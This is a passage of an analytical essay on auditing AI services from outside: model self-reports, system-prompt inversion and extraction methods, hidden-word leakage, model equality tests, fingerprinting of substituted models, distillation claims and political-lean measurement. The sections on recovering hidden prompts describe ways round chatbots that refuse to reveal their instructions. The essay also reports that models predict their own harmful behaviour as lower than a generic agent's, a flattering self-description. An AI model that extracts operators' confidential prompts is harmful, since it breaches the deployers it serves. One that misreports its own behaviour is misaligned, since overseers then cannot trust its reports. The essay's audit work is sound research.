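A self-description that comes from training could still be useful if it described the training accurately. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites some supporting research, in which models accurately described behaviours they had learned in fine-tuning, but it also raises the possibility that training distorts such reports.

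Outsiders have difficulty telling a model's accurate report from a plausible guess. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) argues that conversation alone can't separate the two. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, therefore inserted concepts directly into models' internal states and checked whether the models could notice and name them. Sometimes they could, and the most capable models tested generally did best, but Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Outsiders with black-box access can't run this test because they can only converse with the model.

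Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss whether two examples count as introspection. They don't count a model's explanation of the process behind its own creative writing. They do accept, as a minimal case, an example in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature setting. Temperature has a known true value, so anyone who controls the setting can check the answer. Outsiders have no such value against which to check an account of why a company trained a model in some way.

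In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested self-reports against behaviour on a larger scale. They measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, one of which tested how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the real rates perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track them at all.

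| What the models predicted | Correlation with the target model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Their own behaviour, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Their own behaviour, after seeing the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| "Capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | +0.28 |

Asking a model about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour at least as well as asking it about itself. Averaging what the other models said about themselves predicted the target model better still, at +0.35. Models' predictions about themselves seem to come from a rough theory of how AI assistants behave. For behaviours that would be harmful at a high rate, these predictions were 15 percentage points lower than the models' predictions about a generic agent. Fine-tuning a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions but also changed its behaviour, so its predictions partly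 described the model before fine-tuning.

Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of behaviour, not descriptions of training. I see little reason to expect a model to describe its training more accurately than it predicts its behaviour, though it conceivably could. If a user asks a chatbot whether its maker trained it to favour the maker's products, a confident "no" is probably a guess about AI assistants in general, biased toward a flattering answer. An admission isn't much better evidence, since a leading question can produce one.

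Models can't reliably report the effect of a prompt either. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) asks models whether an edit to their prompt would change their answer. In one example, both models answered no, but the edit changed the answer from 623 to 622. So the retailer's assistant could reproduce the Norvane line word for word and still be wrong about whether it affects its recommendations.

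### Working backwards from ordinary answers

Reconstruction doesn't depend on a model's own description of its instructions. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) developed output2prompt, an early method. They used 25,000 system prompts that GPT-3.5 had written from the names and descriptions of real custom chatbots. They ran GPT-3.5 under each prompt and paired the prompt with 64 short answers to ordinary questions about what the chatbot does.

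They then trained a second, much smaller model to go from the answers back to the prompt. Training adjusts the inversion model's weights θ to make the true prompts as probable as possible:

maximise Σ log p(x | y₁, …, yₙ; θ)

Here x is a prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the answers it produced, and the sum runs over all the training pairs. Given answers from an unfamiliar chatbot, the trained model writes out a likely prompt one token at a time. The questions put to the chatbot aren't about its instructions, so a refusal to discuss them doesn't block this method.

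On new synthetic prompts, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 98.1 out of 100 to the originals. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, the method recovered the general idea but little of the exact wording. Cosine similarity was 89.9, but the BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, was only 6.4.

Where does the rest of the wording come from? By Bayes' rule,

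p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The inversion model's reconstruction depends on how well a prompt explains the answers and how common such prompts are, which the model learned from its training examples. Where the answers leave something open, the model fills the gap with whatever prompts usually contain. Zhang and colleagues' test of different prompt lengths shows this effect. Their method padded short prompts, from an average of 108 tokens to 173, and condensed long ones, from an average of 433 tokens to 204. The cosine similarity stayed above 97 throughout.

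An investigator who wants to know what a company wrote should therefore be careful with any particular sentence in a reconstruction. If few of the inversion model's training prompts mention a favoured brand, its reconstruction of the retailer's prompt may describe a friendly adviser on kitchen appliances but omit the line about Norvane. The model could also add instructions that don't exist. Given answers from the perfect copy in the previous section, it would produce a system prompt that the copy doesn't have.

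The method used by Zhang and colleagues can also miss conditional instructions. They imagine a system prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historical analyst until the user enters "CHANGE", and as a futuristic technologist after that. If no one entered the keyword, the method would recover only the historical analyst role. It would likewise miss a retailer's instruction to favour Norvane only for customers with a wedding list, unless some of the collected answers were given to such customers.

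Newer work gets closer to the prompt's exact words, at least in easier cases. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) trains an inversion model from scratch on text generated by the target model, with the token order reversed. The inversion model learns to predict the previous token, so it can start from the end of an answer and write backwards to the prompt. The method avoids pretrained inversion models because they might infer prompts from general patterns in text instead of from the target's behaviour. From a single answer, it recovered 64.8% of prompts exactly on a small Qwen model and 17% on a Llama model. These were user prompts of around 25 to 30 tokens, far simpler than a company's system prompt.

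Suhail and colleagues also state plainly that the problem may have no unique answer. They define the goal as finding any member of a set, which one can write as

X_y = { x : d(P(· | x), y) ≤ ε }

where d measures how far the answers to prompt x are from the observed answer y, and ε is the tolerance. The true prompt normally belongs to this set, but so may many others. The researchers therefore run each recovered prompt through the target model to see whether it brings back the original answer, which it did exactly in 61.8% of cases on the Qwen model. This is a good test of whether a prompt could have produced an answer. It can't show that the prompt did produce it.

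Exact recovery of system prompts remains rare. Ye, Hu and colleagues, in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, reuse the target model as part of the inversion model, which requires access to the target model's weights. Their reconstructions of 500 synthetic system prompts reached a cosine similarity of 92.78. GPT-4o judged 94.2% of them a match, but only two (0.40%) matched the original word for word.

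### Hidden words in stories

Models also leave traces of their instructions in text on unrelated subjects. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, such as "violin", told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word never appeared, but one story featured a slender stringed instrument whose wood had a warm amber glow.

To measure the effect, Holtzman and West showed a reader model two stories written with different secret words and asked which one went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In most tests, the reader was the same model as the writer. They presented each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever story came first. They repeated the test with a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image associated with the word.

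| Writer | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

In the second column, every model except DeepSeek scored well below chance. The stories were so far from the secret word that the reader usually picked the wrong word. A story written to hide "patience", for example, has a man smashing plates and driving too fast. Someone who knew about the stronger instruction could reverse the reader's choices and be right about 91% of the time for GPT-5.4.

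When told to avoid all associations with the secret word, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. A reader who had seen only a few of them might well have guessed "lighthouse", but the one story written to hide that word was set in a hospital waiting room.

The traces also depend heavily on the task. Short jokes showed no leakage. Opus, for example, told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. A story requires dozens of choices about setting, characters and plot, and a hidden word can influence any of them. A shopping assistant's answer to "which kettle should I buy?" involves far fewer such choices. Holtzman and West also note that their secrets were single words and their readers were models, so the results may not apply to long, structured business instructions or to human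 readers.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) reports a similar effect for hidden numbers and personal details. Ordinary answers carried traces of this information even when the models refused to disclose it, and more capable models leaked more. A model that refuses to discuss its system prompt may therefore still reveal information about it in other answers.

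A trace in a model's output can reveal a topic in the prompt without revealing the instruction about it, which makes the developer's intent hard to infer. When Holtzman and West gave models a word without asking them to keep it secret, four of the five main models wrote stories that a reader could match to the word at least 97% of the time. A story about violins might therefore come from a prompt that says "your word is violin" or from one that says never to mention violins. In another test, they told the models to focus on a decoy word. Llama 4's stories then leaked the decoy 71% of the time, while identification of the real secret fell to about chance. An observer would have mistaken the decoy for the secret, even though the decoy was also in the prompt.

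### Similarity scores can reward the opposite meaning

Researchers usually judge a recovered prompt by its similarity to the original, but similar texts can have opposite meanings. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents an extraction method called ExtraHerO, gives an example. The original instruction is for an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One candidate text keeps nearly all of this wording, but in it the agent "must refuse" to do each of these things. Another candidate keeps the meaning but changes the format and wording.

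| Metric | Reversed instruction | Same meaning, different wording |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| METEOR | 93.79 | 25.30 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The first three metrics mostly count shared words and sequences. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words and should be better at recognising meaning, but it also gave the reversed instruction the higher score. This error is very serious if the recovered text is supposed to show what a company wanted, because "recommend Norvane" and "never recommend Norvane" differ by only one word but have opposite meanings.

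A method can also score high on similarity while recovering relatively few prompts exactly. Suhail and colleagues compared their method with a version of output2prompt on the same small Qwen model. Their method recovered 64.8% of prompts exactly, compared with 25.4% for the output2prompt version, but the latter had the higher cosine similarity (89.4 against 86.1). An average similarity of about 90 might therefore come from near-perfect copies or from texts that only share the right subject.

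Li and colleagues therefore separate fidelity, the similarity of the prompts, from functionality, the similarity of their outputs. The reversed calendar instruction would fail a functional test because the agent would refuse to do its job. But two different prompts can produce the same outputs on every question a tester tries, so functional tests work best alongside a check on the wording.

Li and colleagues took some of their most realistic test prompts from online collections of leaked system prompts. These work as ground truth for comparing extraction methods, because the researchers can install any text as a prompt and try to recover it. But if someone obtained a leaked prompt by asking a model, the model may have invented parts of it, so matching the leaked prompt would not show what the company wrote.

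### From a recovered prompt to a decision

Suppose an investigator has recovered text from the retailer's assistant that includes "prefer Norvane". The best way to verify it is to compare it with an independent copy, such as a prompt that the company has published or one found in its software. Failing that, the investigator can look for details that the model would be unlikely to invent, such as an internal product code that turns out to be correct. The investigator can also run the same rented model with the recovered text as its prompt and check whether its answers to new questions match the assistant's, including on questions that the model would answer differently without the prompt. Passing all of these tests is strong evidence that the recovered prompt is real, though the text could pass the last one even if the instruction had been trained into the assistant's weights instead.

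A verified prompt is more direct evidence of a decision than any comparison of outputs. A sentence that names one kettle brand rarely gets into a prompt by accident. Somebody wrote it, approved it or set up a program that writes such sentences. The text doesn't identify that person or show whether the company authorised the line. A prompt recovered on Tuesday is also weak evidence of what customers saw on Monday, or of what customers who receive a different version see.

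The line's presence doesn't prove that it causes the recommendations either. Proving that still requires comparing the assistant's recommendations with and without the line, and the example with 623 and 622 suggests that asking the assistant can't replace this comparison. A verified prompt that doesn't mention Norvane wouldn't clear the retailer either, since the preference could come from another part of the system or from an instruction that the prompt loads only for certain customers.

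The purpose of an instruction usually remains uncertain even when its wording is known for certain. For example, JustAsk and the decompiled software both show that the instructions for Claude Code's helper agent forbid it to create, modify or delete files. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a layer of security. It may well be one, but a developer could also write the same ban to stop several agents from overwriting each other's work, or because earlier versions kept making edits when they should only have been searching.

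Some prompts give reasons for their instructions. The prompt that Maier and colleagues wrote for the travel assistant mentioned the airlines' sponsorship deals, and a real prompt like that would come close to an admission of the developer's motive. But people write prompts to get a certain behaviour out of a model, so they may include whatever reason works best. They can also leave the reason out, because a model can follow "prefer Norvane" without being told who profits from it.

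## Identifying models and detecting changes by comparing outputs

A retailer that rents a model for its shopping assistant usually relies on the supplier to say which model it is, but it can check by comparing the assistant's answers with answers from another source. This works even if the model reveals nothing about its instructions. People use such comparisons to find out whether a service runs the model it claims to run, whether the service has changed, and whether a developer built one model from another.

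Each question requires a different comparison. To check a supplier's claim, a tester needs a trusted copy of the claimed model. To detect a change, the tester needs earlier answers from the same service. To investigate a model's ancestry, the tester needs the suspected parent and some unrelated models, because any two chatbots resemble each other to some degree.

### Testing whether two sets of answers differ

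The audit of Llama endpoints by Gao and colleagues used a method they call model equality testing. The tester sends the same prompts to the reference and the service, several times each. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt x and answer y,

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

where P is the reference's output distribution and Q is the service's. The test measures how far apart the two samples are, then estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large if the null hypothesis were true.

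To measure the gap, the tester chooses a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two answers are. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average likeness within each sample with the average likeness between them:

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are answers from the reference, and z and z′ are answers from the service.

The simplest kernel scores 1 if two answers match exactly and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tester asks whether Norvane is a good brand, and the answer is "yes" 80% of the time from the reference and 60% of the time from the service, and "no" otherwise. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one from each match with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The squared discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

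Two samples from the same model will also differ a little. To allow for this, the tester can pool all the answers, shuffle their source labels, and recompute the discrepancy, repeating the process many times. The permutation p-value is the share of shuffles that give a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one. If the tester collected ten answers from each source and got eight "yes" answers from one and six from the other, the p-value would be about 0.63, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 80 and 60 "yes" answers out of a hundred each, it would be about 0.003.

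Exact matching fails with longer answers because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. It needs far fewer samples than exact matching, but it can miss some differences. For example, one assistant might say "choose Norvane" half the time and "avoid Calder" the other half, while another splits its answers evenly between "avoid Norvane" and "choose Calder". Both assistants use each word equally often at each position, so the Hamming discrepancy is zero even though they give opposite advice.

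The researchers first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, and compared the original weights with quantized versions and with versions that hid a watermark (a statistical signal in the choice of words). With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

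The test was surprisingly sensitive to fine-tuning. The researchers lightly trained a Llama model on 1,000 programming examples and then tested it on the Wikipedia snippets, which were unrelated to programming. Even after one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. An outsider might therefore discover that a supplier has retrained a model without guessing the subject of the training, though the result wouldn't reveal that subject.

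The summer 2024 audit flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints. The researchers accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights and set a 1% threshold, at which chance would wrongly flag fewer than one endpoint on average. Some of the gaps were large. For example, the outputs of Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were.

Perplexity may still have been serving the right model. In the sample answers that Gao and colleagues print, the Perplexity endpoint continued one book reference three times with the same publisher and year, while continuations from the original weights varied. The researchers had requested a temperature of 1, and the right model could produce this pattern if the service quietly used a lower one. The test can show that outputs differ, but the tester still has to find out why.

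### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The same method can show that a service has changed, but users usually want to know whether it has got worse. A 2023 dispute shows why these are separate questions. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* On a test of whether numbers were prime, accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers thought this proved what users had been complaining about for weeks.

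The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime, so a model could get a perfect score by always answering "prime", or zero by always answering "not prime", without being able to tell whether a number is prime. After trying composite numbers, they concluded that the March version had mostly guessed "prime" and the June version had mostly guessed "not prime". The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running as submitted but didn't make the programming worse.

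Chen, Zaharia and Zou then repeated the test with both primes and composites. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, a smaller drop, but one that still left the June version close to guessing. They attributed part of the drop to the June version less often working step by step when asked. The objection therefore doesn't account for the whole decline, although a model that skips the steps may still be able to do them under a different prompt.

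An equality test would have correctly rejected the null hypothesis in every one of these comparisons, because the behaviour had changed. To show that the model has lost an ability, a tester has to vary the questions, wording and scoring, and find that the newer version still fails. A tester can't tell from either result why the developer made the change. OpenAI could have been cutting costs, improving safety or tidying up how code is displayed, and companies have traced some later complaints about quality to bugs.

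### Putting a name to an unknown model

An equality test can show that a service doesn't match its reference, but not which model it runs instead. To identify that model, researchers collect answers from many known models and train a classifier to recognise each one's fingerprint.

Almost any habit in a model's outputs can help identify it. In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to write down 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 on instinct. Models produce certain numbers, and certain moves from one number to the next, more often than others. A classifier given earlier lists identified the right model 92.72% of the time from a single new list and 97.12% of the time from four.

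These are closed-set results, meaning that the right answer was always one of the 51 models. Such a classifier cannot output "none of these", so if a company serves a newly released model, the classifier will label it as one of the 51, probably a related model.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by its answers to questions about things it only partly knows. Most models agree on common facts, and a model may answer a question that is too obscure differently each time. The method uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one. When asked such questions again, four models repeated their recorded answers 84 to 93% of the time, while other models gave those answers 44 to 79% of the time.

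The auditor counts disagreements with the stored answers and compares them with the rate at which the genuine model disagrees with itself. Suppose that rate is at most 10%. If a service disagrees on 20 of 100 questions, the genuine model would have at most about a 0.2% chance of disagreeing on at least that many.

The method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price tier or a cheaper one. In 30 trials under six deployment settings, it never flagged the genuine model as a substitute, though so few trials can't rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready. When Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms, 7 were inconsistent with the advertised models.

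### The audit of shadow APIs

Some resellers sell access to models in countries where the developers don't offer it, often at a discount. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, so some published findings about a company's model may describe a different one. Anyone who infers a developer's intentions from such findings could blame the wrong developer.

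The researchers bought access to eight models from each of three services. They tested each endpoint with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of queries and finds the known model whose answers are nearest. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) failed verification. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance.

The researchers' results for the 11 failures show a mixture of cases.

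| Sold as | Nearest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, without extended reasoning | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A dated version of DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
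| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

One service appeared to sell GLM-4-9B as GPT-5 at the official GPT-5 price, which looks like fraud. But four of the 11 endpoints matched a larger or newer model from the right company. A reseller has little reason to substitute a better model, so some of these may be classification errors or careless routing. Even in these cases the motive isn't obvious, because one service charged about seven times the official price for the Gemini 2.0 Flash endpoint that matched Gemini 2.5 Flash.

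To estimate the error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three that substituted another model. LLMmap gave false alarms on the honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model equality testing had a similar false alarm rate (4.67%) but missed 18.67% of the substitutions. LLMmap's rate would produce about one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, so false alarms at that rate can't explain 11 failures. The real services may still differ from the test endpoints in ways that raise the error rate.

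A service could provide the correct model and still get abnormal results from it. All three services appeared to serve the genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's API. The researchers suspect that the services had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money, but they didn't establish this.

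They call a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", and state that the term "does not establish operator intent". This caution is right because resellers often buy from other resellers, so the one that takes the customer's money may have been cheated too. To prove that a reseller intended the mismatch, an investigator would need its routing settings or the invoices from its suppliers.

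### False alarms from system prompts and settings

Providers may add a system prompt to every request, which changes a model's wording without changing the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without added system prompts. Model equality testing rejected the match 67% of the time, and RUT, another text-based test, rejected it 53% of the time.

Here the equality test correctly detects that the outputs differ, but it is a mistake to conclude that the models differ too. The test also rejected every pair of different models in these experiments, so it is only about 1.5 times as likely to reject a substitute as an honest provider that adds a system prompt. If one provider in ten substitutes models and the rest add prompts, a rejection raises the probability of substitution from 10% to only 14%.

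AgentProv compares the actions of models rather than their text. Many models now work as agents, calling tools such as a calendar or an email program. AgentProv offers a model several tools that would do the job equally well, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records which one it picks. It repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations, shuffling the order of the tools, and compares the frequencies using an exact-match kernel and a permutation test. The method separated all 630 pairs of different models, and its false alarm rate was 7% when system prompts were added. At that rate, a rejection would raise the same 10% prior probability that the model is different to about 61%.

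Using both kinds of test can narrow down the cause of a difference. If the tool choices match but the wording doesn't, the provider has probably left the weights alone and added something outside them. For the retailer's assistant, this would suggest a prompt rather than retraining, although a prompt that names a preferred tool would presumably change the tool choices too.

Coding agents offer more behaviour to measure. In *Who Is Behind the Harness* (2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues gave them small repair jobs with complications, such as a command that fails temporarily or a test that contradicts the written specification. Models differ in whether they check their edits, how they recover from failures and whether they follow the test or the specification. The classifier picked the right model out of 24 known ones in 91.39 to 98.89% of cases, depending on the harness (the software that gives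 the model its tools and runs its commands). When the audit also included models unknown to the classifier, balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, was only about 80%. The researchers also had to collect separate reference data for each harness, because the same model behaves differently in each one.

Ordinary chat services are harder to identify because their system prompts and sampling settings vary so much. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) starts with questions on the service's own subject, then asks candidate models to continue the service's answers or respond to follow-up questions about them. The idea is that text like a model's own should be more familiar to it. Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidate models, the method's first choice was right 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points better than the best alternative tested. That is useful for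 choosing what to investigate, but an error rate of about one in five is far too high for a public accusation.

### Signs that one model came from another

A developer who has a copy of a model's weights can derive a new model by training them further. A developer who has only the model's outputs can still distil it, which means training a separate model on those outputs.

Anyone who can read two models' weights can easily tell whether one was copied from the other. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites near-perfect results for this kind of inspection and describes inference from outputs alone as much less reliable. *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an output-based method called TRAP on models that did or didn't descend from Llama. TRAP's AUC was 0.67, which means that a randomly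 chosen descendant scored higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper's own method reached 1.00, but the owner has to plant a secret token in the model before anyone copies it.

Distillation is harder to prove because even comparing the models' weights may be inconclusive. The student model has its own weights, and methods that compare weights typically become weak after distillation, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) by Liu, Wang and colleagues.

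A shared training recipe can leave traces in models' behaviour. In the AgentProv tests, the models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on text from its R1 model chose tools in similar ways, whichever model they started from. But the Hermes models, which also share a training recipe across different starting models, each stayed closer to their starting model than to the other Hermes models. The researchers already knew the history of both groups. An outsider would have to infer the history from a resemblance that several different histories could have produced.

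Shared style is the weakest evidence. Two models may use the same phrases because their developers bought data from the same vendor, hired raters who followed the same guidelines or used the same AI judge.

Shared errors are better evidence if they are rare and specific. Two students who both get a hard question wrong may have worked alone, but it is more suspicious if they both give the same wrong answer, such as 1,847. But the KBF results show that models from different companies quite often give the same answers to obscure questions, so an accuser needs to report how many of the suspicious answers unrelated models also give. Liu and colleagues warn of a similar problem with showing that a model was trained on a particular dataset, since training on a similar one can leave the same signs.

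The most commonly cited evidence is a model that misnames its maker, but this can also happen when a web crawl picks up chatbot transcripts that end up in the training data. Such transcripts can also pass phrases, refusals and mistakes from one model to another.

Failing to filter out such text may be careless, but it isn't the same as setting out to copy a competitor. To rule out the web as the source, an investigator would need something that was never online, such as an odd answer that the competitor gave only to the developer's accounts.

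### The accusation of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), their advisory alleges that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

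As SecureWorld describes it, the case rests mainly on how the companies obtained the answers, not on how much their models resemble American ones. The agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, up to millions of queries on a single topic, and requests sent through resellers to hide their origin. MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

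American developers had reported similar patterns earlier in the year. Just Security reports that in February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a single active customer could reach. Coordination between the accounts makes the pattern suspicious, and only the provider can see that coordination.

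Records like these are much better evidence of a decision than similarity in style, because opening thousands of accounts under false details must be deliberate. They are weaker evidence of how the answers were used. Shadow APIs also pool accounts and disguise their customers' locations, so some of the traffic from China could come from ordinary users of a reseller. Millions of queries on one topic fit training better than resale, but a company might also run large numbers of queries to benchmark a competitor.

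The advisory links the extraction to particular products. For example, it links extraction from Claude Fable 5 to Moonshot's Kimi K3. For DeepSeek, it names R1 and V3 but lists several American models that came out after the first versions of both, so outputs from those models could only have been used in later updates.

A developer's description of its own training data can establish what a model was trained on, which no comparison of outputs can. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found that Chinese organisations use the output of leading American models to train domestic ones, in increasingly sophisticated ways. Because the finding is about Chinese organisations in general, it doesn't prove the charge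 against any one of the six.

The agencies were more cautious about the government's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that this is a weaker claim than government direction. SecureWorld adds that the advisory presents no direct evidence of state direction or coordination.

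China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. In the same statement, reported in KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, it described distillation as "a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and accused the US of double standards. The ministry had responded the same way about Kimi K3, denying the distillation and defending the practice, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both arguments can be true, but the second doesn't support the first. The six companies, which know what they trained on, didn't respond to The Next Web's requests for comment.

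CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accept that distillation has legitimate uses. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the companies broke the providers' terms and evaded their restrictions to get the data. Two models trained on the same data would give the same evidence in their outputs, whether or not the developer had paid for that data and had permission to use it.

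The advisory recommends that providers give suspected distillers subtly worse or differently styled answers without telling them, while informing safety researchers and outside evaluators of any such change. This could make output comparisons less reliable, because an independent auditor who sends thousands of repetitive queries from a new account may look very much like a distiller. If the provider then alters its answers to the auditor, an equality test will correctly detect a difference, but ordinary customers may never have received the altered answers.

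## Measuring political lean

An equality test can show that a chatbot's answers about taxes have changed since last month, but not that they have moved to the left. To show that, a tester needs a political scale and a way to place answers on it. A model's lean is a consistent tilt of its answers towards one political side, as measured by a stated instrument. The instrument is part of the definition because the same model can score as progressive on one and centrist on another.

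Researchers mostly measure a model's political lean in four ways: multiple-choice political tests, open-ended questions scored by people or models, pairs of prompts that swap the political side, and ratings by users from different parties.

### Multiple-choice tests

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements about politics, economics and culture. Respondents rate each one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their answers place them on two axes, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using the test on chatbots on the grounds that it makes large comparisons easy and that earlier research found models lean the same way on different questionnaires. The paper concedes that a fixed set of answers can't capture open-ended reasoning.

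Chatbots often don't pick an option on political questionnaires, so researchers force them to choose one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that most earlier studies using the Political Compass Test had forced models to comply with its multiple-choice format. Models gave substantively different answers without forcing. Their answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrases of the statements, and changed again when the models could answer in their own words. If a model that would otherwise reply "it depends on the industry" is forced to choose, its position on the compass may be a result of the forcing instruction.

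Those models are out of date, but more recent studies have found similar problems. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 sensitive issues using five prompting techniques. The models kept some positions across techniques and changed others. Grok-3-mini was the most persistent and Mistral-7B the least. On disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to side with the country whose language the prompt used, so testers prompting in different languages could find opposite leans in the same model.

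*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a leftward result that held across 15 political tests and 24 models. All 15 tests ask about abstract statements, so their agreement doesn't show how models judge specific policies. When the study gave models concrete policy votes, with real trade-offs and arguments, their positions were centrist. People also often support a principle but oppose a specific bill based on it. The abstract result isn't wrong, but it poorly predicts what a model will tell someone who asks about a particular law.

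Forced choice can also produce dramatic numbers. On October 21, 2026, a research team called Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7, through their APIs, whom to vote for in 479 US election races. The models could search the web, and the prompt told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Convovo asked about each race three times. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports the counts:

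| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Most common party among those choices | Democratic, 97.4% | Republican, 91.7% |

The percentages exclude refusals and answers that recommended other candidates. When these are included, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75% of answers and Grok recommended a Republican in 66%. The difference is still large, and the question format alone can't explain it, because both models got the same question.

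The result also depends on the test setup. In a follow-up, Convovo turned off search and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo made both changes together, it's unclear which one caused the refusals. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question, so their users may never see the preference found through the API.

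### Open-ended answers and their judges

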